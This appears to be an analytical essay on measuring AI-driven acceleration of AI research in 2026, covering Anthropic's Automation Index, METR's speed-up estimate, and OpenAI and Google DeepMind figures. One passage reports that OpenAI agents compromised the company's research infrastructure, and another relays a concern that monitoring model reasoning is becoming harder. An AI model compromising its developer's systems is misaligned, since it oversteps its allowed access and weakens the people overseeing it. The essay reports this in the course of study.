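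The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number, because the AI-led share depends entirely on the border between AL3 and AL4. Suppose the judge rates 26 of 100 tasks as AL4. If staff would move ten of those down to AL3 and ten others up from AL3, they disagree with the judge about 20 tasks but still arrive at 26%. If they would move ten down and none up, they disagree about only ten tasks but arrive at 16%. An agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Forecasters who rely on the 26% need to know what share the staff's own ratings would give, and whether that share would have risen as fast since February.

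### Claude as both worker and judge

Claude did much of the work that the index measures, drew up the list of tasks, gathered the evidence and assigned the levels. The judge was a separate model, but it is less independent than an outside auditor would be because both models come from Anthropic and may share the same blind spots.

The company had already used Claude to judge whether coding sessions had succeeded and whether a model had suggested a better next step than a researcher. It had little choice but to use a model if it wanted to rate this much material regularly. The comparison with staff is a meaningful check, but it covers only the last step. If the first agent left a kind of work off the list, nobody would have rated that work.

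The records are probably biased towards AI, because a Claude agent logs every command it runs, while a researcher may settle the most important question of the week on a walk to lunch and write one line about it afterwards. Tasks that people do by thinking and talking are therefore easy to miss, or to mistake for a small part of something Claude did. The records could also understate Claude's contribution, for example if a researcher writes up a result without mentioning that Claude produced most of it.

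According to Park, outside verification would require a method that companies share and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk teams have, and to let them monitor figures like these. In a useful test, outsiders would draw their own sample of tasks from the records, ask the people involved about unrecorded work, and only then compare the levels they assigned with the judge's.

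Anthropic's models change every few months, and a newer judge might rate the same evidence at a different level, even if the list of tasks stays the same. To attribute a rise in the index to a change in the work, the company would need to keep the old judge or have the new one rate the old months again.

### New work and old lists

A frozen task list becomes less accurate as the work changes. A price index has the same weakness: a basket of goods from 1995 contains no smartphones, however much people now spend on them. Suppose a team of researchers spends all its time in July on tasks from the list, and a year later Claude leads all of those tasks. The researchers might be working just as hard on settling conflicts between agents, checking results that no one person has time to read, and deciding which of a thousand finished experiments to believe. The AI-led share would be 100%, but the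 research might still stop if the team left.

Epoch AI had pointed out in June that new tasks might appear and existing ones might become unnecessary. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, but AI researchers might have other ways of passing on what they know. If such a task stayed on the list at a low level, the index would understate how close AI was to working alone. Epoch AI also said that future AI might improve by a route unlike today's research, in which case a list of what people do now would miss the most important developments.

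Anthropic's June report describes staff using Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, including building exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The effect of such work on the index depends on the weights. If every task counts equally and the weights follow the latest records, 800 extra fixes would raise the AI-led share even if AI had taken over no work that people used to do. With fixed weights for each category, the fixes would change the index only if they changed their category's level.

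Anthropic could update the list from time to time, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index. To keep the series comparable, it would have to rate at least one month with both the old list and the new one, and publish the difference.

### Which tasks matter most

The index measures a share of work, but some work matters far more than the rest. A laboratory may spend thousands of hours preparing data and one afternoon deciding which model to train. That afternoon hardly shows up in a list of tasks, but a wrong decision may waste months of computing time.

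Anthropic raised this objection to its own evidence in June. It said that choosing which problems to work on might matter most, and that without this ability Claude would be a capable assistant that could not drive progress alone. The company replied that breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well.

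Anthropic also argued that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which the company estimated at a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would direct far more research than before. More ambitiously, the company suggested that taste may be like other abilities that AI lacked at first and then learned, such as explaining jokes.

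The first part of the reply is a persuasive account of how people make steady progress, but it does not show that Claude could sustain progress alone. Claude could do nearly all the work and still need people, like the machines on Cotra's farms. The work below AL3 in August, which was also less than 10%, may have been the direction-setting, but it could equally have been meetings, confidential matters or jobs that people had never thought of giving to Claude.

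Epoch AI recognised the same gap in its own proposal. It hoped that someone would turn its ratings into a number that forecasters could extrapolate, but said this would be tricky because it requires knowing which tasks AI must take over before progress becomes self-reinforcing. A list of tasks cannot show which ones those are, but it can show where automation has happened, so separate results for each category would be more useful to forecasters than the overall percentage. A rise to 50% that came entirely from engineering would mean something quite different from a rise to 30% that included the choice of experiments.

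### No measure of speed

An automation level records how people and AI divided a task, not how long it took. Claude found the faulty debugging option about ten times as fast as people normally would have, but the repair would still have been at AL4 if Claude had needed a week. Engineers may also hand over a task when doing so saves no time, because the task is dull or because they have something more interesting to do.

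The same index is compatible with very different speedups, as Amdahl's law shows. A generous assumption is that the August percentages are shares of the time the work used to take, with 26% at AL4 (AI-led), 66% at AL3 and 8% below. If the AI-led tasks now go five times as fast, the AL3 tasks twice as fast and the rest at the old speed, the work as a whole goes about 2.2 times as fast. If the AI-led tasks go only twice as fast and the AL3 tasks 1.1 times as fast, the overall speedup is about 1.2 times. Both results describe only how quickly researchers get through their tasks, and the effect on AI capabilities would probably be smaller.

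Anthropic's earlier surveys also suggest that AI can speed up research substantially while people still lead nearly all of it. In February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work, the median researcher claimed to produce about twice as much with AI as without it. Even a much smaller gain would support this conclusion. A forecaster who looked only at the AI-led share would have missed that gain in February, and might have mistaken the later rise in the share for the start of the speedup.

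Converting the Automation Index into a speed would take even more assumptions than Kwa needed to convert lines of code into research output, because the index does not measure output. To estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, METR carried out a separate investigation, which it published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

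## September to November 2026: first readings and the other laboratories

From the day of its release, people used the Automation Index to judge how close AI had come to building itself, although the index does not measure speed. Some thought it showed the beginnings of self-improvement, while others thought it showed researchers using a good tool under supervision. Still others thought outsiders could conclude little from the number until someone other than Anthropic had checked it.

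### What early readers made of the 26%

Anthropic encouraged the first view. It introduced the figures by saying that AI systems had begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and KSL reported in its headline that Claude led "a quarter of work building its next AI models". This is a fair description of partial recursive self-improvement. But a feedback loop also requires that Claude's help be part of the reason the next model is better, and the rise in the AI-led share does not show that. If human researchers alone had made every improvement to Claude between February and August, the share would still have risen as the better Claude took over more of their work.

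On the day of release, Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, treated the index as a tool for the coordinated slowdown that Amodei had proposed the weekend before. He saw a danger in moving from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" and makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The scale requires less than that for AI to count as leading. An AI that repairs a broken data pipeline from a one-line request is already at AL4, so the AI-led share could double while people still chose every research direction.

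A slowdown agreement would also need numbers that rival companies could check. Anthropic described computing power as one of the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify. The index is much harder to verify because it relies on a Claude model's reading of private records.

The second view is older than the index. In January, Toner and colleagues described observers who regarded AI in research as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already used. Compilers, which turn programmers' code into instructions for a machine, are one precedent. Programmers normally use an earlier compiler to build a new one, and they have done so for decades without runaway improvement, because people kept supplying the ideas. Anthropic's figures fit this view too, since people took part in all the work and closely directed most of it.

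The first two views share the same account of what happened in August but differ over whether AI will take over the parts of research that people still do. The index can't settle that while people are still doing those parts.

Park, who summarised the index for Korean developers, came closest to the third view by asking for a shared method and an outside check of the judge. Anthropic has partly accepted this by planning to bring in independent evaluators, but outside access has limits. When METR examined the company's pace in the autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

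The index also depends on Anthropic's policies. If the company required an engineer to choose between repairs before Claude made one, many tasks would drop from AL4 to AL3, although Claude would be no less capable. Anyone who extrapolates the AI-led share is therefore forecasting the decisions of Anthropic's managers as well as the abilities of its models. This is a good reason to distrust a curve drawn through two points but a weaker reason to ignore the rise, because OpenAI's figures for roughly the same months, produced without Anthropic's involvement, also show researchers handing much more work to AI.

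Many comments from November are about METR's assessment rather than the index, so they need to be read more carefully. One example is Mowshowitz's post of 9 November, which warned that time was running out.

### Horowitz's four conditions

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued more specifically against the first view in a podcast released on 16 October. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports his four conditions for a cycle in which models create better successors: lower computing needs, faster training, stronger capabilities, and gains that continue in later generations. "Zero of those four have been met," he said. He pointed out that training was becoming more demanding and that graphics chips and electricity were in short supply.

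Horowitz's firm invests in AI companies, so he has money at stake in what customers, other investors and lawmakers believe about the technology. This could bias him in either direction. Talk of imminent self-improvement may raise the value of the leading laboratories, but it also strengthens the case for regulation and makes it harder to justify funding their smaller competitors.

The index is not evidence for or against Horowitz's condition about computing needs. Anthropic's published figures on how it divides its computing power don't show how much a new model requires. Horowitz's evidence, that training has become more demanding, is ambiguous. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability can fall while the total keeps rising, because companies use what they save to train more capable models. The condition is also stricter than a software feedback loop requires, since the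 loop can continue if the next model is better and uses the same chips for the same time.

A more efficient training method lets a company choose between a shorter training run and a stronger model, so a long run doesn't prove that AI has contributed nothing. But training time does limit how quickly recursive self-improvement can proceed. The index doesn't record how long work takes, so it can't be used to measure this limit.

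Horowitz presumably meant the condition about stronger capabilities to cover only gains that the models themselves had produced. Read literally, it is already met, because new models are plainly more capable than old ones. The index comes closest to the narrower condition because it records who did the work, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement the models produced.

Takeoff speed depends most on whether the gains continue. Testing this would require following several generations of models and measuring whether each contributed more or less to its successor than the one before. Anthropic's index compares only February with August, too short a series to show this, and it does not track how good the models are.

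EconoTimes adds that in full recursive self-improvement a model would have to create its successor independently. Horowitz was right by that standard in October, and the index supports him, since Anthropic found no work at AL5. But his four conditions then amount to one, because until a model has built a successor by itself, there is no such successor whose computing needs, training time or abilities anyone could examine. Failing all four shows that full self-improvement had not been reached, and Anthropic had not claimed otherwise, but it doesn't show how far away it is.

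### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still decide what is worth doing and define the task. OpenAI hopes the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 will also set its own questions.

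At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who maintain its infrastructure.

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.

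The published ratio does not measure how much an agent's day is worth relative to a researcher's, and any estimate of speed depends heavily on that value. If the two were worth the same, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour. Under Redwood Research's rough formula, with the same computing power, research would then go about 2.2 times as fast and AI progress about 1.8 times as fast. If an agent's day were worth a tenth of a researcher's, research would go less than 1.2 times as fast and AI progress about 1.1 times as fast.

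OpenAI's figures on success come closer to measuring useful work. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a short clarification or a rescue, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. Still, agents often needed people during tasks much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition of an intern.

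OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments after attendance fell. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. But OpenAI measured the volume of text, so planning would look small even if agents did much of it. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while a program may take thousands of lines. OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

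The company expected progress to grow more slowly than these measures because some tasks resist automation and computing power is limited. Pauses and restrictions at OpenAI that summer were another reason to expect this. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of critical hacking ability. In the training work OpenAI tracked, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

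In the same month, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, while the company was holding back work on its strongest model. OpenAI acknowledges that the record was partly due to a large increase in computing power.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected safety to increasingly limit progress. In an essay that Kahn reported on, he argued that researchers were losing the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and that general progress would depend more on how far they could trust their monitoring. If he is right, an AI that could do all the research might still have to wait for people to establish that it was safe to continue, and no measure of labour or output would capture that delay.

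In OpenAI's November update, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This average covers large differences between kinds of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex programming tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If a project required one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete both unaided about 20% of the time. Research projects usually involve many tasks, so an agent's weakest skill can determine how often people have to step in.

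The 46% is a share of all attempts at shorter tasks, whereas the September figure on interventions covers only successful attempts at longer ones, so comparing the two does not show improvement or decline.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google reached a different conclusion about its own pace. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also reports that AI was automating some components while people remained involved.

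Decrypt, a technology news outlet, covered the findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

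In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of new code across the company, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) stresses that both percentages cover only new code. That code includes a lot of software unrelated to AI research, so the rise is at best a rough guide to what happened in the laboratory.

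DeepMind's experience shows that a laboratory can have AI write most of its code without speeding up. One explanation, based on Amdahl's law, is that the work left to people, including directing and checking the agents, may have limited its overall speed.

It is less clear whether DeepMind's case is also evidence against treating Anthropic's AI-led share as a sign of speed. A change that a person has to steer may be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how much steering it needs. If most of DeepMind's work was at AL3, DeepMind in October may have resembled Anthropic in February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work. A large speed-up might appear only once agents can finish most tasks with light supervision. DeepMind's evidence would fit that theory as well as it fits the view that automation increases speed only a little.

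Steady progress also doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, since AI may have offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. At DeepMind, it may also have made up for other problems. In August, *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that many people had left DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams and that the laboratory had allocated computing power poorly. It concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of catching up with the best models. That conclusion was far too confident, and Argon's above-trend score two months later counts against it. But if even part of what it reported about departures and computing power is correct, DeepMind is an unusual case, and a laboratory without these problems might have made faster progress with the same automation.

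Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and better organisation. That is plausible, but AI help could have had the same effect, and a single score is not enough to separate these causes. METR faced the same problem at Anthropic and reached the opposite conclusion, that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Both conclusions were judgments based largely on evidence internal to the companies.

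About six weeks after the report, DeepMind's public account sounded different. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind that summer, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) makes clear that he meant the partial form, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu credited the approach with better models and faster releases but did not claim that the process ran by itself.

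His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI can be a major factor in progress that continues at its old speed. Things may also have changed after Google assessed Argon, one of four Gemini 4 models it released between 13 October and 18 November, along with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Four releases in five weeks are poor evidence that each new generation takes less time to build, because the models offer different balances of speed and depth, and a company can develop such variants side by side and release them one after another.

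The two statements also served different purposes. A company has reason to play down the acceleration of its research in a safety report, which assesses that acceleration as one of the risks, while its chief has reason to play it up in an interview about new products. The October finding is still the stronger evidence, because Google tied it to a measured trend and Kavukcuoglu did not quantify how much self-improvement had contributed. Scores for the later Gemini 4 models on the same internal index would show whether the trend had changed.

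### Why the companies' numbers cannot be ranked

The three laboratories count different things, so their figures don't support a ranking. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to repair a data pipeline. The agent finds the fault and writes a patch. The engineer tells it to keep one of the old settings, and the agent corrects the patch, which the engineer approves. The job would have taken a person five hours.

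| Company | What it counts | Published figure | How this repair would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research work found in company records | 26% AI-led | AI-led work |
| OpenAI | Tasks given to agents, where the outcome is clear | Over half of successful tasks of four to eight human hours needed an intervention | A success with an intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes | About 88% needed a person to steer or contribute | A change that needed a person |

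The same repair would raise Anthropic's measure of automation, but OpenAI and Google would count it as evidence of human involvement. If all three companies had made only such repairs, Anthropic could have reported that AI led 100% of its work, OpenAI that every successful task needed an intervention, and Google that every change needed a person.

Other comparisons have the same problem. Anthropic's finding of no work at AL5 does not put it behind DeepMind, where about 12% of code changes needed no person to steer or contribute. A person may still have requested or approved those changes, which would keep them below AL5 on a strict reading. Some may also have been routine updates that simple scripts could handle long before language models. Anthropic's index also covers more than code, including work that is much harder to automate.

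OpenAI's success rates are also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Suppose they hand over 100 easy tasks in January and the agents finish 80 of them unaided. By July the agents can finish 90 of the same tasks, so the researchers add 100 harder ones, and the agents finish 30 of those. The overall rate falls from 80% to 60%, although the agents have improved and now do more of the research. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person, but tasks of equal length can still differ in difficulty. Anthropic's index has less of this problem because it also covers work that nobody has handed to AI.

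As long as a company's methods stay the same, its figures are more useful for tracking that company over time than for comparing it with others. OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on Epoch AI's work, but OpenAI used the list of tasks and Anthropic used the scale of automation levels. To rank the laboratories fairly, outside evaluators would have to sample work from each one and rate all of it on one scale. To find out whether more automation goes with faster progress, they would also have to measure each laboratory's models on the same benchmarks over the same period.

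## 5 November 2026: METR tests whether research had sped up

When Anthropic published its index, a team from METR was already at the company investigating whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks, which a program or another language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and most of the evidence that persuaded METR is not public.

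### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that also includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

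The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) stresses the value of the dates in these records that show when a model became available to most employees. A model starts helping with research when staff get it, before the public launch, so a timeline based on launches puts progress inside the company too late and leaves out any model that never launches. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

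METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### From benchmark scores to a speed-up factor

The only detailed measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. A plain average would not work, because companies don't run every model on every benchmark and old benchmarks become too easy. The index relies instead on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from whatever scores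 exist. In a simple version of the method:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one point higher scores 73%.

Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Few scores link Anthropic's benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

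An analyst can measure a change of pace by plotting each model's score against its date, then fitting one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it. The speed-up factor is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. METR estimates a factor of 1.9 for the period since October 2025. In dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter who redrew METR's chart estimates that the recent line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier line rose by about 15. Chan and Huamani quote METR's own version of the comparison, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

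As dprkay points out, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model can complete. A line almost twice as steep therefore means that this length doubles in little more than half the time. If it had been doubling every eight months, a line exactly twice as steep would have it doubling every four, and it would grow eightfold in a year instead of almost threefold.

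### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its estimate of 1.9. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to turn benchmark results into points on a scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

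The scale has this much influence because ability has no natural unit. Suppose a piano pupil takes two years to pass grades one and two, and one year to pass grades three and four. The pupil is learning twice as fast only if the later grades are as far apart as the earlier ones. If grade four is too easy, the pupil may not have sped up at all. A curriculum could set the spacing between piano grades, but AI models have nothing comparable, so the spacing between their ability levels has to come from a statistical assumption.

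Benchmarks that models have nearly solved make the problem worse. In the formula above, with a equal to 1, a model three points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95%, and one four points above scores 98%. That one-point gain adds only three percentage points, compared with 23 in the middle of the scale. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated in this way. Small differences in benchmark results near the top, and assumptions about the few tasks still unsolved, therefore strongly affect the newest models' capability scores, which determine the slope of the recent line.

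The estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real progress and the Anthropic-only estimate is better.

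There is some reason to take the lower figure seriously. The acceleration that Epoch AI found across all developers dates from April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline period starts. If Anthropic had a slow stretch before late 2025, as METR thought possible, some of its later gain could have come from catching up with a pace the field had already reached. Anthropic would still have accelerated, but its gain would be weaker evidence of what AI can do for a company that was at the frontier all along.

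The scores of unreleased models are evidence against a single jump in April 2026 with no lasting change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that adding these scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in a system card (the report on testing that it publishes with a model), to about 1.9. Someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump, because Anthropic's Mythos models were so much stronger than their predecessors. Such a jump might come from training an unusually large model and need not happen again.

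A mixture of the two is still possible. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the chart quite well. The ratio was 1.69 if the new slope began ten weeks after employees first had an early version of Mythos, which allows time for its help to show up in later models. If so, the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. These estimates come from one person redrawing a chart with few points, but both ratios are within METR's interval. A speed-up that is still growing would matter more to forecasters than a steady one of the same average size.

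METR based its overall judgment of "about twice" on more than the index, including evidence it could not publish. It said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and some members of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This matches the speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland's group took from METR's findings when they checked their August forecasts. The same calculation gives only about 1.3 if it starts from 1.4, the estimate for all developers' models.

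To reach its guess, METR had to consider other explanations for the faster pace. The most obvious was that Anthropic had used more computing power to train its models, which usually improves performance. METR had internal figures for training compute and was confident that this was not the cause. Training runs were still growing, but they were also growing during the baseline period, so the old pace already includes the effect of that growth. Training compute could explain a faster pace only if it had started growing faster, and METR did not find that it had.

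But companies need computing power for experiments as well as training runs, because experiments tell researchers which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to match, because ideas that nobody can test are worth little. He uses Redwood Research's rough formula, in which four times the labour with the same compute makes research about 2.15 times as fast. If the company also multiplies its experimental compute by four, research goes four times as fast. The extra compute then accounts for 45% of the speedup in proportional terms, because its exponent in the formula is 0.45.

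Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. He reasons from what Anthropic would want to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. And if the company enlarged its experiments because AI had made them worthwhile, AI was arguably still the cause. But his objection is a good one against extrapolating the acceleration. A software feedback loop is supposed to run without more chips, whereas an acceleration that needs a matching supply of chips can continue only as long as the company can buy or reassign them.

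People at Anthropic did not agree on the causes either. One researcher, cited by Brinsa, said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring. A further researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

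METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI became the main cause later. The Automation Index weakly supports that order of events. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026, four months after METR's line becomes steeper, and 26% in August. The support is weak because AI can speed people up without leading any work, but it would be odd if work led by Claude, which hardly existed until spring 2026, had been the main cause of a change in autumn 2025.

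Employees' estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Under Redwood Research's formula, that would make research about 3.9 times as fast. Overall AI progress would then be almost three times as fast (two thirds of 3.9, plus one third for larger training runs), near the top of the range METR would have found unsurprising. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason, because people voted with emoji reactions and earlier studies had found such answers too high. Still, the median answer to a more careful survey in March was four, and at least some of the rise since then probably reflects a real change.

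The assessment is closest to the index on autonomy. Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. This agrees with Anthropic's finding of no work of any kind at AL5, but METR's statement concerns importance as well as autonomy. If Claude had begun to handle some routine chores entirely alone between August and October, the index would have risen above zero at AL5 and METR's statement would still have been true. A single autonomous discovery about how to train models could make METR's statement false but barely change an index of 542 categories.

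The two studies suggest that AI can speed up a laboratory considerably without working alone or leading most of the work. About two thirds or more of the measured work in August was still at AL3, under close human direction. If METR is roughly right, that was enough to produce most of a doubling in pace. The absence of autonomous work is therefore less reassuring than it may have seemed in September, since some of the risks people associate with full automation, such as having less time to notice trouble, depend on speed. The AI-led share is also a weaker warning sign, because the pace might double before that share reaches 50%. METR's interviewees described "signs of life" which suggested that significant autonomous contributions could come soon.

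### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

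The gap matters most for forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottlenecks would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Forecasters need that finding more than the 1.9 figure, since a company could double its pace once and then stop accelerating. Readers can redraw the chart of AECI scores, as dprkay did, but the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. METR also published no figures for separate stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether AI helps mainly with the early stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, or with later reinforcement learning.

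Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason could be sincere, since Anthropic has called for a slowdown and would undermine that aim by helping others speed up, but a company with less creditable motives would give the same reason.

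Others found it unacceptable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, called it irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace to release less data than OpenAI had, and wanted the labs to compete on openness. OpenAI did release more data. It published success rates by task length, which do not measure the speed of progress but can be used by outsiders to test a forecast.

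Mowshowitz took the redactions to imply that METR had a stronger case than it could make in public. That may be true, since METR found the hidden evidence most informative. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let outsiders check the reasoning, but they might well still disagree about the answer.

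Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. The estimate of speed does not depend on this check. But Anthropic had published its own figure for the computing power that goes to safety research in its September report, and no one outside the company has checked it. That figure would be one of the more important numbers in any agreement to slow down.

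### Anthropic's own estimates

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published a lower estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past. These comparisons can give different results. If discoveries have become harder, so that without AI the company would now progress at 90% of its old pace, AI that doubled the speed of progress would bring it to only 1.8 times the old pace.

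METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

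METR was right about this. When reasonable changes of method can move an estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03, and saying that the speed-up is below two implies more precision than the measurement has. Anthropic could reply that it had given its honest best guess and did expect the true number to be lower. But readers of the public version couldn't know how close the guess was to two, or that the company thought the true number might be above it.

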